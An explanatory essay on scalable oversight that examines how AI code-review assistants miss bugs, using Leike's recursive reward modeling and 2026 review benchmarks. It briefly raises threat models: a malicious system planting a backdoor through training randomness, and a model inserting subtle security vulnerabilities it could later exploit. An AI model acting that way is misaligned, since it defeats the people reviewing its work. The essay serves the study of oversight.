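# AI Checking Assistants That Find Only Some Bugs, and Whether Oversight Gaps Accumulate

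## Why a clean report from a checking assistant proves little

An evaluation assistant is an AI system that helps a person judge another AI system's work, most often by pointing out bugs in code. Such assistants are one form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge reliably alone. Jan Leike (2023), then head of alignment at OpenAI, described a recurring example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One language model writes an entire codebase, which may contain many subtle bugs. People are not good at finding bugs, which is why so much software has them. So a second language model reads the code and points out possible bugs, such as a line that does something unintended on a particular input. The person can then check each one, which takes far less effort than finding it would have. Leike added, "But you might not find all the problems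 in the code base."

Developers who use coding agents spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and may want to hand the reviewing to AI as well, according to Yang, He and colleagues (2026) in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. The best review agent they tested caught 71.9 percent of a set of known bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, warns that anyone who uses them as the only safeguard may merge defective code into the main codebase. Whether the remaining bugs pile up depends on what a person may conclude when the assistant has nothing more to report.

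### Training on judgements people need help to make

Leike was more concerned with training than with software teams. The standard way to make a language model behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Leike explained it to 80,000 Hours in 2023, people say which samples of a model's output they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The first model then learns by trial and error to produce output that the reward model scores highly.

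In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) liked this arrangement because the person only has to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out how to reach it. But the arrangement works only as far as the person can judge the outcome. The paper's examples of work that people struggle to evaluate directly include machine code, a corporate network and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may take years to appear.

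They propose recursive reward modeling to get past that limit. A person first trains an agent, A₁, on unaided judgements. At each later step k, the person trains Aₖ with the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helping to judge outcomes. Suppose Aₖ is being trained to write a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to score them is slow and expensive, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of those jobs is simpler than writing the novel. The scheme depends on the assistant's task being easier and narrower than the task it helps to judge.

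In the 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels on this basis. People can reliably evaluate level 1 tasks by themselves. For level 2 tasks, they need help from an assistant trained only on level 1 tasks. For level 3 tasks, they need a level 2 assistant, whose own work they can judge only with help from a level 1 assistant. The level of checking is the number of layers of assistants between the person's own judgement and the work, so it is zero for Leike's level 1, one for level 2 and two for level 3.

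Leike placed the codebase at level 2 on the assumption that the assistant finds every bug. He said evaluating the codebase would still be easier than writing it "if the assistant was like perfect at finding all the bugs", but no existing assistant is. An exchange with the audience raised another problem. Proving that a bug is real sometimes takes a complicated test case, and judging that test case is itself a level 2 task, which requires another assistant to look for bugs in the test. Leike also said he did not know how to tell which level a given task is on, and toward the end of the session he allowed that plenty of tasks probably don't fit any level.

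### Is evaluation easier than generation?

All of this depends on Leike and colleagues' assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as giving it, but added that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation.

Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives the fullest defence of the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His most interesting example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews together take about 12, yet review committees agree on whether to accept a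 paper 77 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that a short review can detect something real about a paper's quality. It is weaker evidence that reviewers find flaws, since two committees that overlook the same mistake also agree.

Two of the essay's exceptions concern code. The first is work built to deceive, which may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Leike's example is a backdoor that a malicious system plants in a model by controlling only the randomness during training. A reviewer who has never heard of the trick will pass the training code. The second exception is code that is too risky to run before review. Leike wrote that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He cited Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that rules out any general procedure for deciding, from a program's text, non-trivial questions about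 what the program computes.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why evaluating a solution should be easier than producing one, which is that only producing one requires searching a vast space of possibilities. For facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this gap to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

Both accounts fit the person in Leike's example, who has a specific bug report and only needs to recognise that it is right. They don't fit the assistant, because it has to search for bugs that no one has pointed out yet, across every input and every interaction between the parts of the code. The search is just as large when the assistant does it instead of the person. The claim that "evaluation is easier" is therefore true for confirming a report, but much less certain for evaluating a codebase.

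### Confirming one bug and ruling out all of them

Leike and colleagues made the difference precise with an analogy from logic. Plain reward modeling resembles solving a formula of the form ∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ(x)". The agent proposes a behaviour x, and φ(x) is true if the person approves of it. Their example is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed one is quick.

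With an assistant, the formula gains a second part:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The claim being checked has the form "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y)." In the codebase example, x is the code and y is any objection someone might raise against it, such as a claimed bug together with the input that triggers it. φ(x, y) means that the code survives the objection. One agent proposes x, the assistant answers with a y, and the person judges that single pair.

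The person never goes through every y. The words "for all" are the assistant's responsibility, and a perfect assistant could discharge it: if any objection would succeed, it would produce one, so its silence would establish that none exists. A real assistant turns up only some of the objections. Call the ones it turns up S(x). After checking them all, the person knows this:

for all y in S(x), φ(x, y)

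This formula replaces "no flaw exists" with "the assistant found no flaw". The original formula implies it, but not vice versa. If the assistant finds nothing, S(x) is empty and this formula is true of any code, good or bad.

Arithmetic gives a simple example. If an assistant reports that 83 divides 8,051, a person can confirm it by multiplying 83 by 97. If another assistant tries every number from 2 to 50 and reports nothing, the person learns only that 8,051 has no divisor in that range. The number still isn't prime, because both of its factors are larger than 50.

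Programmers have known for half a century that a clean test report proves little. Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence", and the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he knew there were exceptions. If a function has only a few possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct, but nobody can do that for a large codebase.

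In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base a method for comparing AI models on this asymmetry. A witness is their term for an object that certifies an error, such as a failing test or a counterexample to one step of a proof. A person can check a witness by reading a small part of the work. If it holds up, the answer is wrong, but if no critic produces one, "we know only that the answer survived scrutiny". They therefore define an acceptable answer relative to a particular set of critics, a verifier and a fixed budget, and acknowledge that stronger critics might find errors the weaker ones missed. Even the easier conclusion, that an answer is wrong, depends on their stated assumption that the verifier never upholds a false witness, and human reviewers sometimes do.

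Both Marro and colleagues and Leike's 2022 essay partly address this problem by letting a critic object that the work gives too little evidence to check. Leike imagines code that relies on some number being prime but offers no support for it. The assistant can point out the missing support, and the person rejects the code. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wrote the code, and it works even when the assistant cannot find the bug itself. However, the person also rejects correct code whenever its author cannot show why it is correct, and the assistant still has to notice that the support is missing.

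### Recall, precision and missed bugs

Suppose a codebase contains ten bugs. An assistant files eight reports, of which six describe real bugs and two are false alarms. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 6/8, or 75 percent. Its recall, the share of the bugs that it reports, is 6/10, or 60 percent. The reviewer confirms the six real bugs, dismisses the two false alarms and finds one more bug unaided. The remaining three are missed bugs, meaning bugs still in the code after the person and every assistant have finished. If the reviewer then approves the code as correct, that is a false acceptance.

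| | Count | Can the reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 8 | Yes |
| Correct reports | 6 | Yes, by checking each one |
| Bugs in the code | 10 | No |
| Missed bugs | 3 | No |

The reviewer can work out precision in an afternoon by going through the eight reports. Calculating recall requires the total number of bugs, ten in this case, which nobody knows outside an invented example. Researchers therefore use code with some known bugs, either revealed by the project's later history or inserted on purpose (seeded bugs). This measures recall only on the *known* bugs, and a checker may do better or worse on the others.

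A clean report is still worth something. Suppose a change has an even chance of containing one bug, and the assistant has 70 percent recall and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance that the bug is there falls from 50 percent to about 23 percent. For a small change with little at stake, that may be enough. The figures are much worse for a whole codebase. With twenty bugs, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being caught, the assistant misses six on average and finds all twenty about once in 1,250 tries. If it reports fourteen and the developers fix them, a second run may well report nothing while six bugs remain.

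Reviewing the assistant's report for gaps is also hard. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer. They then had models review keys with planted errors. The models noticed an added wrong answer six to seven times as often as they noticed that a right answer had been removed. The paper's explanation also applies to bug reports: a reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page, but has to redo the original task to find a missing one. In the main experiments, the models answered without reasoning first. Allowing reasoning closed a related gap, between judging items and listing them, when a short rule defined the list, but did not reliably close it when the models had to write tests for code. No short rule defines a list of bugs, so the result for code tests is probably the better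 guide, though extending the findings from answer keys to bug reports is an inference.

### Where the misses could go

Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that when a person splits the evaluation of a task into parts and gives them to assistants, the split "needs to be exhaustive". If nobody assesses some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if assistants check a novel's plot, grammar and characters but not its originality, training could produce a competent copy of an existing book. They hoped to have one agent propose the split and another criticise it by suggesting what it leaves out. The second agent would then have to spot omissions, the kind of error that the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments were worst at noticing.

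They also left open whether errors accumulate, and the question has a different meaning in each of three places.

- **In a codebase over time.** Each accepted change can leave a few missed bugs behind, and later changes build on top of them. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raised a deliberate version of the worry, in which a model slips in subtle security vulnerabilities and adds to them until it can exploit them.
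- **Through training.** When judgements made with an incomplete check become training data, the reward goes to code in which the assistant found no flaw, whether or not the code has one.
- **Across levels of checking.** An assistant that people trained with another assistant's help may inherit the gaps in that help, and then help to judge the next one.

The 2018 paper is concerned with the last of these, because its argument that the whole chain of agents stays aligned works only if the errors stay bounded. Leike has since grown more optimistic about alignment in general, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he still described supervising models whose actions people no longer understand as an unsolved problem. He also reported little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers after much of a year's work on scalable oversight.

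## How many bugs AI reviewers find, and how difficulty changes it

Whether oversight gaps accumulate depends first on their initial size. In tests published in 2026, AI reviewers reported anywhere from 8 percent to almost 80 percent of the known bugs. Much of that range comes from differences in which bugs the researchers included and which systems they tested.

### Where the list of known bugs comes from

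Most software teams review code one pull request at a time. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers read and comment on before anyone merges it into the main codebase. The easiest way to measure an AI reviewer's recall is to count how many of the problems in those comments it also raises. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) did this with eight models on 100 pull requests, and no model detected more than 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had flagged.

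Yang and colleagues object that human comments include nitpicks and leave out valid points an AI reviewer might raise. Scoring an AI reviewer against these comments therefore counts a skipped nitpick as a miss and gives no credit for finding a real bug the humans overlooked.

Scoring is also difficult because two reviewers can describe the same problem in different words. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) converts each human comment into an executable test. A coding agent revises the pull request based on the AI's review, and the review counts as useful if the revised code passes. This is clearly better than comparing wording, but the score still depends on the human reviewer's preferred solution. In one of the paper's examples, the AI reviewer proposed raising a field's maximum length, but the test required a different type of field, TextField, so the review failed.

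*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,269 tasks built from pull requests that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. Models did worse as the number of rounds increased, and they were more likely to miss complex or inconspicuous defects. To keep the data clean, the researchers excluded any pull request later found to have introduced a bug. Those are the cases in which human reviewers approved faulty code, and they matter most for understanding which bugs reviewers miss.

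The alternative is to wait for people to find, report and fix bugs after a merge. Each fix reveals a bug that the original review missed. To turn these bugs into a test, researchers have to work out which pull request introduced each one. They usually use the SZZ algorithm, which takes the lines that the fix changed or deleted and finds the previous change to them. For example, if a fix in June corrects line 40 of a file, and that line last changed in a pull request from March, SZZ identifies the March pull request as the source.

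This often goes wrong. The March pull request may only have renamed a variable on that line, years after someone else wrote the faulty logic. A fix that only adds a missing check has no old line to look up. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, also describes bugs whose cause and fix are in different files, and bug-introducing changes that the algorithm's own filters discard.

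Checking how often SZZ is right is also hard, because the researchers doing it usually don't work on the projects and can misjudge where a bug came from. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) collected fixes in which the developers named the change that caused the bug. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) generated artificial project histories in which the change that caused each bug is known. They argue that a real history mixes so many factors that an overall score can't show why a tool failed.

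Human comments and later fixes have one gap in common: a bug that nobody has found appears in neither.

### How CRBugBench works

CRBugBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, draws on both kinds of evidence but includes only bugs that a person identified and someone then fixed. They started with popular, actively maintained open-source projects in five programming languages.

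The bugs found before merging came from review comments in which a reviewer pointed out a problem and the code's author then addressed it. A language model filtered a sample of 8,639 comment threads, removing those about style, naming, tests and other matters that weren't bugs, which left 865 threads.

For bugs found after merging, they collected fixes linked to a written bug report and used SZZ to trace each fix back to the change that likely introduced the bug. They kept the strongest matches from each project, then had a language model check whether the lines SZZ identified had introduced the bug. This check cut the pairs by 37 percent, from 1,168 to 736, which gives some idea of how unreliable SZZ is on its own. After further filtering, they sampled 500 bugs of each kind, for 1,000 tasks across 98 projects. They got another 800 tasks by running the same procedure on two very large company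 codebases.

The researchers also inspected 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected with the information available. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 80 to 97 percent. Some of the "misses" are therefore probably faults in the benchmark, and even an excellent reviewer might not score 100 percent.

In each task, the AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time and the pull request's title and description. It can search the files and run code, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. Three language models then vote on whether any finding matches the known bug, and their verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 40 reviews. The main score is the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the top five findings, on the assumption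 that developers will read only a few.

To stop the reviewer from looking up the answer, the researchers deleted all later history from the project and restricted internet access. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, still retrieved about 25 archived web pages in one task. An AI-assisted audit of the logs found no cheating.

### What the best reviewers caught

Claude Opus 5 came first of the ten models tested, catching 71.9 percent of the bugs. People had found half of the bugs before merging, and it caught 79.6 percent of these. It caught 64.2 percent of the other half, which people had found later. A review cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. The table shows some of the models.

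| Model | Recall, bugs found before merging | Recall, bugs found after merging | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 47.7 percent, and Opus 5 reached 71.9 percent in July.

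Part of that gain comes from longer lists, though. Opus 5 reports more than six findings per review and Opus 4.6 fewer than two and a half. If only the first finding on each list counts, Opus 4.6 catches 36 percent of the bugs and Opus 5 catches 42 percent, so Opus 5's lead shrinks from 24 points to six. A developer who reads all five findings still benefits from the improvement. But CRBugBench measures only recall. It doesn't score the remaining findings as right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms came with the extra bugs.

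More reasoning effort also helps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, went from about 36 percent at the lowest effort setting to about 57 percent at the highest, which cost 23 times as much.

Recall on bugs found after merging matters more than the headline figure for whether oversight gaps accumulate, because these bugs had already got past human review. The best model would have caught nearly two thirds of them, and each of the other nine would have missed about half or more. Every model did worse on these bugs than on the ones reviewers had caught, by between 15 and 23 points. This suggests that bugs that are hard for people to notice tend to be hard for AI reviewers too. Tracing errors may account for some of the difference, because only the bugs found after merging were traced using SZZ.

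### Which bugs are harder to find

The chance of catching a bug varies widely around the average, so Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how that chance depends on several features at once, including the size of the change, the kind of bug and the AI model doing the review. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80 percent chance means odds of 4. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, and a ratio below 1 means they fall.

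The last column below converts each ratio into a probability for a bug that the reviewer would otherwise have an even chance of catching.

| Feature, with the others held constant | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the change itself | 2.621 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
| The change mixes more kinds of files | 0.795 | 44% |
| The change is larger (by one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.591 | 37% |
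| The change is a bug fix, not a new feature | 0.521 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability, not basic function | 0.454 | 31% |

Visibility has the largest positive ratio. A bug counts as visible if the changed lines are enough to reveal it. To find other bugs, the reviewer needs to know something about the project, read other files or run the program. Severity has the next-largest ratio, which is somewhat reassuring because it means the missed bugs are less serious on average than the ones caught. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers train and instruct these systems to concentrate on high-impact problems.

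A pull request that fixes one bug can easily introduce another, and AI reviewers missed these bugs more often than bugs in new features. The researchers suspect that the reviewers focus on whether the fix works.

In this kind of model, odds ratios multiply. For example, a reviewer with an 80 percent chance of catching a visible bug in a change of average size would have about a 60 percent chance if the bug weren't visible in the change. If the change were also one standard deviation larger, the chance would fall to about 47 percent.

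Neither the programming language nor the size of the repository (the whole codebase) made a significant difference. For repository size, the researchers guess that this is because judging a change usually requires only the code around it.

These are all associations. The researchers didn't put the same bug into a small change and a large one. Large changes might come from more rushed authors, or from parts of a project that are harder to follow, and the odds ratio for size would then reflect the effect of something the regression didn't measure. Labeling errors could also distort the visibility estimate, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed only fairly well with human labels. Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend splitting unrelated changes into separate pull requests, but the odds ratio for size doesn't show how much recall a team would gain from this.

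### The drop on proprietary code

Four of the strongest models also reviewed the 800 tasks from company codebases, and their performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. These codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Repository size made no difference in the open-source tasks, but that may not hold for codebases more than thirty times larger.

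Only 22.8 percent of the company bugs were visible in the code change itself, compared with 46.1 percent of the open-source bugs. Adjusting for this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. Large private codebases also depend on in-house knowledge that no public source contains.

A model may also have seen some of the answers in training, because the open-source projects and the fixes for their bugs are public. The company code was certainly not in the training data. CRBugBench can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of harder bugs. If memory matters much, the open-source score overstates how well the model would do on any new code, including code that another AI has just written. The proprietary results would then be the better guide, even for a team working on a small public project.

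### Why another benchmark finds only a third

In *CR-Bench-v2*, from November 2026, the best systems detect about 33 percent of known defects, less than half the share Claude Opus 5 found on CRBugBench a month earlier.

The researchers built the benchmark from SWE-Bench, a widely used collection of bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects, by tracing each fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. They tested nine systems on 174 of these pull requests, each with one known bug. Eight systems combined one of four models with one of two review procedures. In the simpler procedure, the model reads the change once and lists the bugs it sees. In the other, called Reflexion, the model does the same, then rereads the change for bugs it missed and revises its list. The ninth system was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google.

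One model, GPT-5 mini with Reflexion, appears in both benchmarks. It detected 33.7 percent of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4 percent of the CRBugBench bugs that were found after merging. The near match is partly luck, since the tasks and procedures differ, but it suggests that the two benchmarks are about equally hard for the same kind of bug. Because *CR-Bench-v2* contains only bugs found later, its 33 percent should be compared with CRBugBench's 64.2 percent rather than 71.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the models, since the strongest model in *CR-Bench-v2* was GPT-5.2, which is older than Claude Opus 5.

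How many bugs a reviewer finds also depends on its tools. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose inner workings Google doesn't disclose, the systems in *CR-Bench-v2* couldn't run code or open other files. This is a serious handicap when a bug isn't visible in the change itself. *CR-Bench-v2* used a language model to filter out such bugs, but the model was prompted only to check whether the fix corrected faulty behaviour that an earlier change had introduced. A bug can pass that filter and still be impossible to see without opening another file.

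With Reflexion, GPT-5.2 detected 46 percent of the high-severity defects in *CR-Bench-v2* and GPT-5 mini detected 49 percent, but each detected only about 27 percent of the medium-severity ones. The two smaller models tested, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference in detection rate between the two severity levels.

On average, the judging models rated 78.0 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool detected only 8.1 percent of the known defects. Both can be true because "useful" covered any reasonable suggestion, including advice on style or performance. The judges were also instructed to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. A developer using the tool would see mostly sensible comments and could not tell from them how many bugs it had missed.

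There is now only weak evidence that pushing AI reviewers to find more bugs generally lowers the useful share of their comments, though it may still do so in some systems. In *CR-Bench*, an earlier version of the benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that Reflexion raised GPT-5.2's recall from 27.0 to 32.8 percent but lowered the useful share of its comments from 83.6 to 66.1 percent. They called this a fundamental trade-off. In their follow-up, *CR-Bench-v2*, which used more models and three judges instead of one, Reflexion raised both figures for every model.

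Pereira and colleagues also reported precision of only 3 to 5 percent, which is the share of comments that identified the one known bug in each task. Under this measure, a correct report of a different bug counts as a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that their list of issues for each pull request may not be exhaustive, and precision calculated against a single known bug means very little.

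Even the recall figures are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 mini with Reflexion scored 27.6 percent in the first version and 33.7 percent in the second. The first version used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. The second used three judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strictest of them for eight of the nine systems. Differences of a few percentage points between benchmarks therefore don't mean much, though a difference between 33 and 64 percent does.

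### Newer results

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes a benchmark that GitHub introduced in October 2026. It uses representative pull requests and a list of real issues drawn from several sources. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, queried the public leaderboard six days later. The top entry, a version of GitHub's own Copilot reviewer, found 26 percent of the confirmed issues with 87.8 percent precision.

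If Foma's reading of the leaderboard is right, this is the clearest example yet of a reviewer that is nearly always right when it reports a bug, but misses so many that a lack of comments is weak evidence that the code is sound. The low recall is compatible with CRBugBench's results, because a list drawn from several sources probably includes more of the issues in each pull request, many of which no human reviewer raised. A commercial product also has good reason to make only a few reliable comments. Still, the low recall suggests that the 71.9 percent figure depends on each task having one confirmed bug.

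Companies that sell AI reviewers also publish figures, which deserve less weight. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, an article by the vendor DeepSource, notes that the review tool Greptile scored 82 percent in its maker's test and 45 percent in a rival's test on the same five codebases. But vendors do try new models early. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reported a gain of about 4 percent in labelled bugs caught with a model newer than any in CRBugBench. A gain of that size would leave many known bugs unreported.

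### Bugs that are on nobody's list

The database SQLite has a reputation for having very few bugs, but in 2026 its developers fixed one that had been there since 2010. They had apparently not known about it until that year, according to *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026). The bug occurred only when two operations collided with precise timing, and the developers had to add special testing code to trigger it on purpose. Any benchmark built from SQLite's history before 2026 would have omitted this bug, so a reviewer that missed it would have lost no points.

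A simple formula shows how much such bugs could matter. Let u be the share of all bugs that nobody has found yet. Then:

true recall = (1 − u) × recall on known bugs + u × recall on unknown bugs

If recall on known bugs is 71.9 percent and half of all bugs are unknown, the reviewer's true recall could be anywhere from 36 percent, if it catches none of the unknown bugs, to 86 percent, if it catches all of them. Benchmarks of known bugs can't narrow this range, because they measure neither the share of bugs that are unknown nor the reviewer's recall on those bugs.

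There is some reason to expect the lower half of the range, because every model in CRBugBench did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed than on bugs they had caught. A bug that has escaped everyone for years may be harder still. Logic bugs, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, are good candidates for going unnoticed that long because they rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

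AI systems are now finding many bugs that people had overlooked. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the work found new flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, while proving security properties of 123 open-source libraries, also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

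These discoveries show that u is not small, even in mature software. They don't show what share of the unknown bugs the AI found, because nobody knows how many there were. For example, a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. The model found even more in the first half of May, so the 231 bugs from April were far from the full list.

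## Why an assistant leaves a bug unreported

An assistant can leave a bug unreported because it never looks at the faulty code, looks but doesn't recognise the bug, or recognises the bug but omits it from the report. These failures look the same to someone reading the report, but they need different remedies. For example, better search tools help when the assistant never reached the faulty code, but not when it found the bug and didn't report it.

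Recall is the product of the three steps:

recall = P(looks) × P(recognises | looks) × P(reports | recognises)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle term is the chance that the assistant recognises a bug once it has looked at the relevant code. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, or about 58 percent. Out of 100 bugs, the assistant never looks at the code containing 10, fails to recognise 18 of the other 90, and leaves about 14 of the remaining 72 out of its report. It misses about 42 bugs in total, even though no single step is especially bad. Looking at all the relevant code would raise recall only to 64 percent, while perfecting either of the later steps would raise it to 72 percent.

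The 14 unreported bugs are probably the easiest to recover, because the assistant has already done the hard work on them. Changing its instructions might be enough to get it to report them.

### Reaching the right file and naming the wrong bug

Yang and colleagues logged every review on CRBugBench. For six of the strongest models, they compared the files each review opened and commented on with the file that contained the known bug. The models opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of reviews, reported some problem in it in 80.2 percent, and correctly diagnosed the bug in 56.2 percent. They therefore never opened the faulty file in 4.4 percent of reviews, opened it but reported no problem there in 15.4 percent, and reported a problem there without correctly diagnosing the bug in 24.0 percent.

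| How far the review got | Share of all reviews | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the faulty file | 4.4% | 10% |
| Opened it but reported nothing there | 15.4% | 35% |
| Reported a different problem there | 24.0% | 55% |
| Reported the known bug | 56.2% | – |

Finding the right file is clearly not the main difficulty. But when the model opens the file and still doesn't report the bug, the logs can't show which of the three steps failed. A file can be thousands of lines long, so the model may have opened it without attending to the faulty line. The logs also don't distinguish a bug the model failed to recognise from one it recognised and left out.

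Claude Opus 5 reported something in the faulty file 91.9 percent of the time but diagnosed the bug 75 percent of the time. So in about two thirds of its misses, it commented on the faulty file but reported something other than the bug.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found much the same for security flaws. In 68 percent of the misses it examined, the AI reviewer had reported a problem in a file where the flaw originated, but had described a different mechanism. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, left part of the program pointing to memory it had already released. All eight reviewers commented on the right file, but four described a leak, which is memory the program never releases. A developer who believed them would look for a place to release more memory, which wouldn't fix the bug. Some of the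 other misdiagnoses may be less clear-cut, because the researchers did not recheck the judging model's decisions.

A wrong diagnosis can still help, because it sends a person to the right file, and a careful person might find the real bug there. It can also do harm if the person fixes the imaginary problem, or shows that it doesn't exist, and then considers the file checked.

The same study found that reviewers caught about seven in ten security flaws that originated in one file but fewer than four in ten that originated in five or more, even in changes of similar size. Size itself had little or no association with recall in this study, but a substantial one in CRBugBench. Perhaps larger changes tend to contain more scattered bugs, so size partly reflects scatter when scatter isn't measured.

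### Why looking may be harder outside a pull request

The figure for opening the right file is high largely because a pull request comes with a list of changed lines, and the faulty file is almost always among the files it changes. An assistant auditing a whole codebase, as in Leike's original example, has no such list.

*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can trace a reported failure to its cause in a distributed system, meaning software that runs across many machines. The agents often reached the relevant code, but they performed much worse when the report didn't name the faulty functions or files. They seemed to settle on an early hypothesis and had trouble revising it. An assistant auditing untested code has even less to go on, because it doesn't know whether anything has gone wrong.

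If an assistant looks at the buggy code 95.6 percent of the time in a pull request but only 50 percent of the time in a large codebase, its recall would fall by nearly half even if it recognised bugs equally well in both. The 50 percent is made up for illustration, and no result described here measures the real figure. Recall on pull requests is therefore an uncertain guide to how well an assistant would audit a finished codebase.

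### Reading code without running it

AI reviewers mostly read code and rarely run it, so they can miss bugs that are much easier to see in a program's behaviour than in its text. In Yang and colleagues' logs, 75 percent of turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result) were spent reading and searching files, and 8 percent were spent running code.

Claude Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and this helped it find a few bugs that other models missed. In a task on yt-dlp, a video downloader, it tested the changed code on nine archived web pages and found that the code worked on only two. In another task, it installed a set of developer tools and built a small test project to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

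Its reviews also lasted longer. Half of them ran for at least 35 turns, while half of GPT-5.6 Sol's had ended by turn 17. The researchers think this may partly explain the difference in recall, although a more capable model may find more leads to follow.

Many of the failures involved bugs that weren't visible in the change itself. The models also sometimes took the author's word for what the code did. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour, and every model approved a condition that didn't implement it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

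These examples come from a close reading of only 20 tasks, chosen because the models' results differed, so they don't show how common the problem is. But it is worrying for AI-written code, because a coding agent usually writes the description as well as the code. If the agent has misunderstood its own work, a confident description passes the mistake on to the reviewer.

### How much more effort helps

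If reviewers miss bugs because they stop too early, making them work harder should help. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests, and the other 35 as correct.

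Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access. Each review ended with a pass or fail verdict. The table gives the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that passed.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
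|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

For Opus 5.5, the extra catches came without extra false alarms. It rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting.

In 18 of the 90 low-effort reviews, Opus 5.5 produced no reasoning before its verdict. It passed all 18 patches, and six of them were wrong.

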